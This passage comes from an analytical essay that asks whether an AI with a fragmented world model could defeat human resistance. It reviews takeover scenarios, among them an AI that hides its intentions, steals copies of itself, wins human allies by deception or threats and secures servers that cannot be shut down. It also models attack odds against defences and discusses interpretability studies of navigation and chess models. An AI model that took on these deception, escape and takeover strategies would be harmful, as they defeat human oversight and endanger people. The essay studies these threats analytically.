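Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that includes a story about an AI called Sable taking over the world. Sable has to hide its intentions, steal a copy of itself from its developer and start a pandemic through biological laboratories. Kraus points out that people could make each step harder with better monitoring or security, and that billions of humans and perhaps billions of other AI agents might want to stop any single agent from taking over. If a plan needs every step to succeed, moderate improvements in defence at each step add up. Suppose there are six steps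 and better defences cut the AI's chance of success at each from 95% to 80%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the plan falls from about 74% to 26%. If the AI can retry a failed step or find a way round it, its chance falls much less.

### Automation needs order

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives a more specific reason why success in peaceful settings might not carry over. Lindsay argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, but prediction is useful only with good data and sound judgement about what to predict and how to respond. Both depend on institutions such as shared standards, which keep data comparable, and laws, contracts and habits, which make people's behaviour fairly regular. War disrupts all of this, because enemies lie and break agreements, and allies disagree about their aims.

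Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell proposed in 2017 for tasks suited to machine learning. These include well-defined inputs and outputs, plentiful examples, clear feedback, and a subject that doesn't change rapidly. He finds that war makes nearly all eight conditions hard to meet. The exception is tolerance for error, since armies make mistakes all the time and carry on. If AI speeds up war, as many expect, the subject it has to learn will also change faster. The list is partly out of date, though, because one condition excludes tasks that need long chains of reasoning and broad background knowledge, and language models have become much better at both.

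The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar case in 1985 about the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan for an automatic shield against ballistic missiles. Fire-control software has to assume something about the enemy's weapons and decoys, and the enemy can change them on the day of battle. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Likewise, a wrong assumption is fatal to an AI agent under attack only if the agent can't correct it in time, so the speed of the conflict may matter as much as the quality of the world model.

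Lindsay is discussing armies that use AI, not an AI that fights humanity, and he accepts that militaries can automate their more institutionalised tasks, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. His argument implies that a hostile AI that worked through fraud or hacking would keep many of the conditions automation needs, because banks, offices and computer networks are among the most orderly environments. He also observes that more institutions offer more opportunities to subvert them. The AI would lose those conditions in an open war, or if the institutions it was exploiting broke down. Lindsay expects subversive conflicts to be long and inconclusive, so the AI might not win quickly even through fraud or hacking.

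### What robust agents must know

None of these arguments proves that a poor world model leads to failure. Two theorems from Google DeepMind come closer. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision with limited information and receives a payoff, or utility, $U$. The payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns information into decisions, and $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. The agent's regret is the expected payoff that it loses by not following the best policy:

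$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

The environment then changes. In a *local intervention*, someone fixes, shifts or scrambles one variable without regard to the others. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all such interventions and their random mixtures. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every change in $\Sigma$, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment that satisfies

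$$\left|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)\right| \le \gamma(\delta) \quad \text{for every variable } V_i.$$

$P(v_i \mid pa_i)$ is the true probability that a variable takes the value $v_i$ given its direct causes, and $P'$ is the reconstructed probability. The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the environment.

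The contrapositive is the part that supports the argument about resistance:

$$\text{if the error exceeds } \gamma(\delta) \text{ somewhere, then some } \sigma \in \Sigma \text{ causes regret greater than } \delta.$$

So if an agent's decisions don't reflect an accurate causal model, there is at least one change that it handles badly.

A small example shows how such a flaw can stay hidden. Every night, an agent bets on whether a door is locked, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The door is locked on 20% of nights, but the agent believes it is locked on 40%. It always bets on "unlocked", as it would if it knew the truth, so its regret is zero. Then a guard starts locking the door on a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of nights, and the agent learns what $p$ is. The true chance of a locked door is now $0.2 + 0.8p$, but the agent thinks it is $0.4 + 0.6p$. It should switch to betting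 on "locked" once $p$ passes 0.375, but it switches at about 0.167. Between those two values it makes the wrong bet, and its regret can be as high as one third. The switching point also reveals the agent's mistaken belief, and the proof uses such points to reconstruct the model.

The second theorem concerns new goals instead of changed environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the agent goals that consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. They measure regret as a failure rate $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent, so that for every such goal

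$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

From the choices of any agent that meets this standard, an observer can recover the probability $r$ that a given action leads from one given state to another. If the recovered value is off by $e$, then

$$e^2 \le \frac{2r(1-r)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}.$$

This kind of world model predicts the effects of actions. Marcus means something closer to a physics engine, with lasting objects and properties, and he doubts that a function that only predicts the next state will be enough for AGI.

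Rearranging the inequality gives the minimum failure that a given error implies. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of working, but the probability recovered from the agent's choices is off by 20 percentage points. With $n = 101$, the inequality requires $1-\delta \le 0.5/(100 \times 0.2^2) = 0.125$. So for at least one goal with up to 101 sub-goals, the agent must achieve no more than an eighth of the best possible success rate. Small errors matter more in long plans, which fits titotal's expectation that a plan to defeat humanity would contain mistakes.

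Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal without any world model if its goals require only the right immediate result. They also infer that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent can't be sure of long-term success unless it learns as it goes. How fast it learns depends on how fast the world responds, which supports the point about slow and visible experiments.

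The difference between the theorems matters in static settings, where an agent can achieve every goal without knowing what causes what. Suppose a guardroom lamp is lit exactly when the guard is awake. An intruder can tell from the lamp whether the guard is awake without knowing whether the lamp wakes him or he switches it on. If someone cuts the wire, the intruder does need to know. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, so even excellent performance on many goals in a fixed setting doesn't show that an agent can handle interference.

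### From some failure to the failure that matters

The contrapositives guarantee that a bad case exists, but an opponent may not find it. In the door example, a guard who locks the door every night does the agent no harm, because the agent then bets correctly despite its false belief. To harm the agent, the guard has to choose a value of $p$ between about 0.167 and 0.375, and he has no reason to choose one in that range unless he knows what the agent believes. Opponents who can practise against an agent may find such a case, as researchers did with strong Go programs, but many defenders get only one encounter.

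The agent may also never face the case in which it fails. $\Sigma$ contains interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, including many that no defender could bring about. The goal on which the agent fails may also be one that it never pursues. For example, an agent that is trying to steal money doesn't need to be good at growing wheat. Even a relevant failure may not be decisive, because regret compares the agent with the best possible agent, not with its opponents.

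The theorems also assume environments much simpler than a conflict. The first assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes most of what an intruder does. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents that do affect their environment, and a follow-up listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) examines that case. The second theorem requires the agent to see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part. The original proof also requires fixed transition probabilities, but a defender who adapts keeps changing them.

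An accurate causal model wouldn't make an agent safe from opponents either. Richens and Everitt prove that such a model is enough for low regret when the agent knows what has changed. The agent can still fail if an opponent secretly changes a lock, just as an unannounced street closure can delay a driver who knows the map.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, yet the transition probabilities recovered from their choices were accurate on average. An agent can therefore have a largely correct world model and still fail badly at particular tasks.

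The same argument applies to the people resisting the AI. No guard, bank or government copes well with every possible change, so an AI that looks for changes they handle badly may find one before they find one that it handles badly.

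## The case that agents can overcome resistance without a coherent world model

People who expect a hostile AI to overcome resistance don't usually claim that it would understand the world perfectly. Some think numbers and speed would make up for its mistakes. Others think any AI able to win would have too few weaknesses for people to exploit.

### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity if they worked together against it. He leaves aside why they would want to. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely takes $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run. The computers that trained it could then supply

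$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of its work, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on each one.

People could respond by switching off the servers the AIs run on. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they see a chance to act together, as participants in a revolution often do. In the meantime, they could acquire servers that are hard to shut down. Human allies, recruited through promises, deception or threats, could rent the machines, or the AIs could make a company's own servers appear to be doing their normal work. He compares the danger to a huge population of highly skilled people on another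 planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives a reason to think the number of AIs matters more than how intelligent each one is, which is that most human power comes from shared knowledge and coordination. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, so we shouldn't expect one AI somewhat smarter than a person to match it. Hundreds of millions of AIs might, but Grace points out that power also depends on what a society allows its members to do, and AIs may have no wages, legal rights or positions of trust.

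Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the AIs cooperating. AIs with similar training might share goals, but even slightly different goals could set them against each other. He also assumes that each copy can already do a skilled person's remote work, which rules out very large gaps in its knowledge of that work. So he claims only that AIs could win without understanding the world better than people do, not that badly confused AIs would win.

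### What failures by weaker systems show

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains that writers on AI governance use "warning shot" for an event, often one that causes harm short of extinction, that could persuade people who are still waiting for evidence of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that such an event would reveal much about the systems they fear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last second, so a failed attack would almost certainly come from a much dumber AI. They also argue that primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon, and they likewise don't expect a partly capable AI to cause a proportionally smaller disaster.

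Part of this case is true by definition, because a system able to defeat humanity can't have a weakness that lets humanity defeat it. But developers may build many weaker systems first, and one of those may attack. In the comments on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal distinguishes the threshold at which an AI can escape and attack people from the threshold at which it can succeed. titotal thinks the second is much higher and expects many AIs to fall between them.

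A commenter there replied that AI might cross the gap quickly, since Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best living players within months. titotal answered that Go programs could practise against themselves, whereas self-driving cars took much longer than expected, partly because of freak events on the road. titotal thought taking over the world would be more like driving than Go. *Preparing for a warning shot* also says the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings is weaker than it used to be, because AI systems have uneven abilities and progress may be slower.

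In *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "Hollywood logic" to assume that a superintelligence must have a critical flaw, such as an inability to understand love. The taxi models had a different kind of flaw, which came from their training routes rather than from the lack of a special human quality. Finding out whether a more capable system has similar gaps requires testing.

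Even if it does, there are at least five ways in which it might still overcome opposition.

### Replanning after each step

The taxi models got no feedback when they chose a street that didn't exist. Most agents get some feedback on their actions, and this can make up for a poor world model. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting who will open a window. It only needs to measure the temperature and control a heater that raises it.

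Suppose that a plan has $n$ steps, that the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$, and that it notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its mistakes. If one unrepaired mistake ruins the plan, the chance of success is

$$\left[1 - e(1-c)\right]^{n}.$$

In a 100-step task with a 5% chance of error at each step, an agent that repairs none of its mistakes succeeds 0.6% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds about 61% of the time, although its world model is no better.

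This works only if mistakes show up in time and the agent can undo them. A bank that quietly reports a suspicious transfer to the police gives the agent nothing to react to, and a defender may disguise a failed step as a success. The agent also needs some understanding of the situation to interpret what it sees. If it learns from mistakes more slowly than people do, it may repeat them for a while.

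*Contra EY* objects that stories of AI takeover assume a plan that works without much trial and error. An agent that replans doesn't need such a plan, but titotal's point about slow and visible experiments still applies. The formula keeps $e$ fixed, whereas $e$ would rise after each visible mistake against defenders who respond to what they notice.

### Choosing familiar ground

An attacker can often choose a plan that avoids the gaps in its knowledge. An AI that understands software well but office politics badly could look for security holes and avoid the politics. Two of the activities in Karnofsky's account, making money by trading and renting servers, also take place largely on computers, where an AI has probably had the most practice.

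titotal and a commenter on *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* debated this using the example of a backflip. titotal argued that an AI put into a robot body couldn't do one on its first try, however many manuals it had read. The commenter replied that the AI would know this, so it would choose a plan without backflips or manipulate a human into training it to do them. According to titotal, though, a plan to conquer the world can't avoid unpractised steps, such as running a secret global conspiracy.

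How far an AI can avoid its weak points depends partly on its goal. There are many ways to steal money, so an AI thief can choose the one it knows best, but an AI trying to subdue the world's governments has to deal with governments even if it understands them poorly. Grace also describes a possible future in which plans can become only slightly more complicated before uncertainty about the world makes them fail. In that case, some steps would be unreliable for any planner, and there might be no safe way to avoid them.

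The agent also has to know where its model is weak. It can't learn this from good results on ordinary tasks, since the taxi models completed nearly all their undisturbed trips despite their fragmented world models. Choosing the starting point also doesn't let the agent control where the rest of the contest takes place. A getaway driver may plan a route through streets he knows, but the police can close the bridge he meant to use.

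### Strategies that work against any opponent

Some strategies limit an agent's losses whatever its opponent does, so the agent doesn't have to predict the opponent at all. Rock-paper-scissors has one. Suppose that a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The player's average score depends on the opponent's move:

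| Opponent's move | Player's average score |
|---|---|
| Rock | $p - s$ |
| Paper | $s - r$ |
| Scissors | $r - p$ |

The three scores always add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all of them are zero. They are all zero only when $r = p = s = 1/3$. A player who picks at random with these probabilities breaks even on average against everyone, including an opponent who knows the strategy. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points per round to an opponent who notices and always plays paper.

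The even mix is a minimax strategy, one that makes the player's worst average result as good as possible. If $x$ is the player's mix of moves, $y$ is the opponent's and $U(x,y)$ is the player's average score, the strategy guarantees

$$v = \max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,U(x,y).$$

In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that such a strategy exists in every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He also proved that the opponent has a strategy that holds the player to at most $v$.

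The same approach works in the two-box test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a foe learns the agent's habits. An agent that chooses a box by coin toss each time finds the reward half the time, however carefully the foe studies the agent.

The game limits how much a minimax strategy can guarantee. With ten boxes and one reward, the agent can guarantee itself a success rate of at most one in ten. A minimax strategy can also do worse than other strategies against weak opponents. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, but playing paper would win every round.

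Minimax lets an agent do without a model of its opponent, but the agent still needs a model of the game. To work out the right mix, it has to know the rules, the moves available to each side and what each outcome is worth. Real-world defenders can invent moves that the agent left out of its calculation, and conflicts often involve third parties whose interests match neither side's. Even in chess and Go, where the rules are fixed, the full calculation is far too large, so programs have to approximate it. The approximation can leave errors for opponents to find.

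*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that competition teaches players to stop making exploitable mistakes, so an AI would only have to make decisions slightly more consistently than its human adversaries. The essay's example is the computer game Dota 2, where an average player is rated about 2,000 and the best about 14,000. If every 1,500 points triples the odds of winning, the 12,000-point gap gives the best player odds of $3^8$, or 6,561, to one.

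Those odds describe ordinary matches. A rating averages over the opponents a player happens to meet, so it can miss a weakness that none of them has looked for. A small, steady advantage is enough if the contest has many rounds and no single mistake is fatal. But if one discovery could lead to a shutdown, rare mistakes matter more than average performance.

### Many copies and many attempts

If an AI makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95% ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). On this view, an AI with a poor world model could still win even if nearly all its attempts failed.

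The calculation changes if a failure can end the series. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ or leads to an exposure that stops all further attempts with probability $x$. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI tries again. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of eventual success is

$$p + p(1-p-x) + p(1-p-x)^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{p+x}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and $x$ is 10%, the AI wins only about 9% of the time, no matter how many copies it has. If $x$ is 0.1%, it wins about 91% of the time. Having many copies therefore helps most when failures have few consequences and are hard to trace, as when an AI searches software for security holes. It helps much less in an open attack.

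Exposure might not stop every copy. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) suggests that one failed attack could prompt other AIs to attack immediately because they expect a crackdown. There would be more attacks, but they would be badly prepared. A laughably poor attack might also make people complacent, though titotal doubts that the complacency would survive a series of increasingly strong attacks.

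Copies may also share their mistakes, like the AIs with correlated forecasts in titotal's toy model. If they do, 300 copies of a taxi model on the same trip would all take the same non-existent street. To gain much from their numbers, the copies would have to try different plans or learn from one another's failures. They would also have to survive between attempts. According to *The Problem*, Anthropic associates ASL-4, one of its higher risk levels, with thresholds such as an AI's ability to replicate, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

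### Flaws on the defending side

An AI with a fragmented world model might win because its opponents' models are worse. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect humans to respond poorly, though they are discussing warning shots and not world models. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic drew worldwide attention to the subject, and scientists still disagree about whether a leak caused it. Yet such research was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them.

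People's understanding of AI itself is also limited. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its developer can't find the cause in that way, and instead retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

Defenders don't need an accurate model to be effective. The reaction to the Chernobyl accident, wise or not, helped to slow the building of nuclear reactors for decades, despite what titotal calls a surprisingly low death toll. A government that misunderstood why an AI had attacked could still order the data centres to close. That order would fail if the AI had already found computers beyond the government's reach, which is why Karnofsky emphasises servers that are safe from shutdown.

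Defenders also begin with most of the money, legal authority and allies. Grace sees no reason to assume that greater intelligence always outweighs such advantages, since elephants are much smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People would also have AI tools of their own, so an AI would have to overcome people using those tools. And defenders tend to miss different things, so a forged invoice that fools the accountant may not fool the supplier. An AI that has to stay hidden must deceive everyone who might raise the alarm, so it is in a much worse position than one that only needs a single careless employee to give it a password.

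### Where the two cases part

The two sides disagree first about why an agent fails when it has to take a detour. If its internal map is broken, similar failures are likely wherever it has to rely on that map. If the map is good but the agent uses it badly, letting the agent search several routes or correct a mistake might prevent the failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with titotal about whether very capable agents still break when people search for their weaknesses. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI capable of defeating humanity to have no weakness that people could use against it. titotal expects gaps to remain in areas where the AI has had little practice, however well it does elsewhere.

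The third dispute is over whether language-model agents recover when people or events resist them. Most of the five replies allow the agent to make mistakes, so they depend on how many it fixes and how often a mistake exposes it. An agent with a patchy model could overcome a good deal of resistance if it usually notices when a path is blocked and finds another, but not if it keeps trying the same path or reports success when it has failed.

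## What failure under a detour shows about the model inside

A taxi model that makes an impossible turn may have a bad map of the city, or it may have a good map and a wrong estimate of its position. A test that records only the turns can't distinguish the two. Vafa and colleagues attributed the failures to a bad map. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published a study that looked for a map in the internal activity of the most robust of the taxi models, the one trained on random walks.

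### Looking for the map inside the network

The model is a transformer that processes each token through 48 layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of 1,600 numbers. To see whether these states identify the taxi's position, the researchers averaged them over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the average over the whole city. The difference is a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space that represents that intersection. On rides they had held back, they then checked which intersection's average was closest to the current state. For 99.6% of intersections, the closest average identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time.

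A map includes the streets between intersections, so the researchers trained eight linear probes (very simple classifiers), one per compass direction, to predict from the current state which intersection a move in that direction would reach. At intersections not used in their training, the probes picked the right one out of 4,516 for 89.2% of legal moves. With shuffled answers, accuracy fell to 0.03%, so the probes weren't supplying the map themselves.

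A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, so the next test changed the information. Suppose the taxi is one move north of its destination, and another intersection is one move west of the destination. While the network computes its next move, the researchers subtract the direction representing the taxi's real position and add the one representing the other intersection. If the network uses this information to choose its move, it should now turn east instead of south. In 200 trial scenes, the network made the move that suited the false position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used randomly chosen intersections for the edit and 0% without an edit. Across the city, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

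The network also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. Staying on the streets is therefore a different ability from reaching a destination, and the network can lose much of the second while keeping the first.

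### How a good map produces wrong turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the way the network stores its map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions. That is far too few for all the directions to be perpendicular, so they overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks, describes how networks can store more features than they have dimensions, though the features then interfere with one another. When one intersection's signal is active, it partly activates the signals of others.

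Let $w$ be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, $\cos\theta$ its overlap with the signal for some wrong one, and $e$ the noise that happens to favour the wrong one. The wrong intersection then has a reading of $w\cos\theta + e$, and it overtakes the true one when

$$e > w\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

With an overlap of 0.65, a true signal of 500 withstands noise below 175, but a signal of 250 withstands only noise below about 88. (The units are the network's own, and both signal strengths are within the range the researchers measured.) When the signal is weaker, less noise is therefore enough to make the network act as if the taxi were somewhere else.

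Most such slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so the network usually confuses the taxi's intersection with another that has the same legal moves, and the next turn is legal anyway. The network also uses the positions it registered over the previous moves, which often lets it recover the correct position. In a sample of difficult rides, it recovered from about two thirds of its slips within five moves.

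The signal becomes very weak in situations that training rarely covered. In the random-walk data, a typical ride starts nine moves from its destination. States where a ride is still 20 moves away after 60 moves make up just 0.1% of ordinary driving. On the long routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps, they make up 5.4% of states and 57% of the illegal turns.

For this model, the damage from detours comes from repetition, which puts the taxi in the same kind of state. A single forced move is nearly harmless, since the position signal changed about as much after one as after the model's own moves. But the legal turn that the model ranks lowest almost always leads away from the destination, so an adversary who repeatedly forces that turn leaves the taxi far from its goal late in the ride. States at least 40 moves into a trip with at least 20 still to go were 80 times as common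 under these detours as in ordinary rides (32.3% against 0.4%).

To check the explanation, the researchers reinforced the signal for the taxi's true position after every move. With the adversary overriding three moves in four, the share of successful trips rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but it removes only about a quarter of the failures. Some of the remaining failures were of a different kind, with about one trip in ten ending at the wrong place without any illegal turn. The repair also requires someone who knows where the taxi is. Many agents can get similar help by checking their surroundings, for example by listing the files in a folder, unless an opponent has tampered with what they see.

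The researchers also reinterpret the compression test, which compares two routes to the same corner. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the network had the right corner for both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came later, on the long continuations that the test then required. When the researchers kept the same routes but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Results from Teoh and colleagues also suggest that a model with a low score can still handle detours. One of their models, trained to predict several moves at once, had a compression score of 0.32, compared with 0.65 for the standard model. Yet it completed 87% of trips with heavy random detours, slightly more than the standard model.

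### The models that do lack the map

Detour tests do reveal something about maps. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two models trained on shortest paths and on two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues. The last column gives the share of trips that succeed when an adversary overrides three in four moves.

| Model | Intersections readable | Streets readable | Position edit works | Detour success |
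|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, also predicts its own next state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 87.1% | 78.5% |

The models that collapse under detours lack a usable map, so the detour test ranked the models correctly. Vafa and colleagues were largely right about the shortest-path models, but they misdescribed the best model, which had a sound map but had difficulty tracking its position on it.

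"Lack" needs a qualification, because a purpose-built probe can still read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model 92.3% of the time, much as Vafa and colleagues' own probe did. But when the researchers edited the position along the directions that probe had found, the model made the intended move in only about a fifth of cases. The model seems to carry information about its position without using it much, though it does have a working sense of which direction the goal is in.

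Among the models with good maps, the detour score depends more on how often a model loses its place than on the quality of its map. The small random-walk networks handle detours better than the large one, although their maps are no better overall. They lose their place three to six times less often, perhaps because they trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Someone who saw only the detour scores might well conclude that the small networks had better maps.

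A model that fails after almost any detour, even a mild one, may well lack a map, while one that fails only under heavy interference may just be losing track of where it is. This rule of thumb comes from five small networks in one city. An agent that only loses track of its position may just need better practice or a reliable way to check where it is.

### Having information and using it

Language models show a similar gap between what they represent and what they do. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *deployable* representation, which helps cause the model's response, from an *inert* one, which researchers can read but the model doesn't use. They gave four open models the words along a walk through a hidden grid, where each square had an arbitrary word such as "city" or "wing". As the walk went on,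 the models' internal activity came to mirror the grid's layout. The models could continue the walk directly, but they struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply.

In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. The highest accuracy was around 40%, on the smallest grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75% right on that grid, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better in early 2026 but still weren't reliable.

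Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same gap in an agent that acts. They put gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a 9×9 grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. From the model's internal activity they estimated $q$, its belief about the state it was in, and from its choices they estimated $g$, the value it placed on each state. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the belief-action gap is

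$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right],$$

the value that the agent gives up by taking $a$ instead of the action that its own beliefs favour. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. Its estimated beliefs became less certain in the meantime, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the grid. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

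These gaps are rough estimates. The value model predicted only 45% of the agent's choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues don't claim that their measurements identify the cause of any one failure, and the three collisions are examples that don't show how often such failures happen. Still, they show that an agent can describe an obstacle correctly and run into it anyway. A defender watching from outside would probably conclude that the agent hadn't noticed the wall.

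A model may also fail off its usual route because it doesn't use all the ability it has. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small network on 16 million human chess games. From the normal starting position, it beat the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish in 70% of games. After 20 random opening moves, it won only 17%. Karvonen then compared the network's activity in games between strong players with its activity in games between weak ones, and added a signal based on the difference. This raised the win rate after a random opening to 43% but hardly changed it from the normal position. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to continue a game in the style in which it began, so after a senseless opening it predicted the moves of bad players even though it could play better.

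### Five opponents at the chessboard

The taxi model failed against a crude adversary, and the language models failed without one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, by Balogh and Jelasity, measures how many more failures a better adversary can find.

They tested chess models for soundness, which means that a model never produces an illegal step after any legal history. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after the history $s$ and $m(s)$ is the model's move, a sound model satisfies

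$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ after which a legal move exists.}$$

A single illegal move shows that a model is unsound, but soundness can't be proved by any number of games without one. The researchers trained 24 models, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess engines. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections chose a legal move at least 99.75% of the time.

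Each model then played Black from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from its own training games. White always moved legally and won as soon as the model broke the rules. One version of White moved at random. Another played whatever the model itself considered most likely, which kept the game on familiar ground, and a third played the legal move that the model ranked lowest, as in the taxi experiment. The fourth tried to confuse a probe that read the board from the network's activity. The fifth looked ahead. For each of its legal moves $a$, it checked how likely the model was to answer with an illegal move $b$, and it played

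$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the model gives to $b$ once $a$ has been played. The table shows how often four models with standard next-token training broke the rules.

| Training games | Random moves | Model's favourite | Lowest-ranked | Probe-confusing | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 42% | 95% | 89% | 99.6% |
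| 2 million random | 85% | 41% | 84% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 17% | 52% | 54% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 11% | 29% | about 7% | about 6% | about 39% |

The lowest-ranked move did no more damage than a random one, and sometimes less. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most moves a model rates as unlikely are practically random to it. The look-ahead opponent was the strongest against every model, and it pushed the failure rate close to 100% for most of them. Testing the third model only with strange moves would have put its failure rate at about half, when the look-ahead opponent pushed it close to 100%.

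In the taxi experiment, by contrast, the choice of detour made a difference for the random-walk model when interference was heavy. The internal measurements suggest that this is because unlikely turns tend to lead away from the destination, so their effects add up, whereas unlikely chess moves have no common direction. Unlikely moves help an opponent only when they lead to situations the model handles badly, so unlikelihood alone is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

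Some of the look-ahead opponent's wins are weaker evidence of a flawed world model than they seem. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, about half of the wins came from the model declaring the game over too early, which breaks the rules but is a narrower fault than losing track of the pieces. Many models also broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, so an opponent could beat them just by prolonging the game. As in the taxi test, the first illegal move ended the contest.

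The probe-confusing opponent made the probe err but was still weak. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board a probe reads has little to do with the model's choice of move. But when Karvonen erased a piece from his network's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal for the altered position, against 41% without the edit, which suggests that the network does use its board. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the move is nearly determined. The board may well have mattered in earlier layers. In the taxi model, for example, position edits worked best at layer 11 of 48.

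### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

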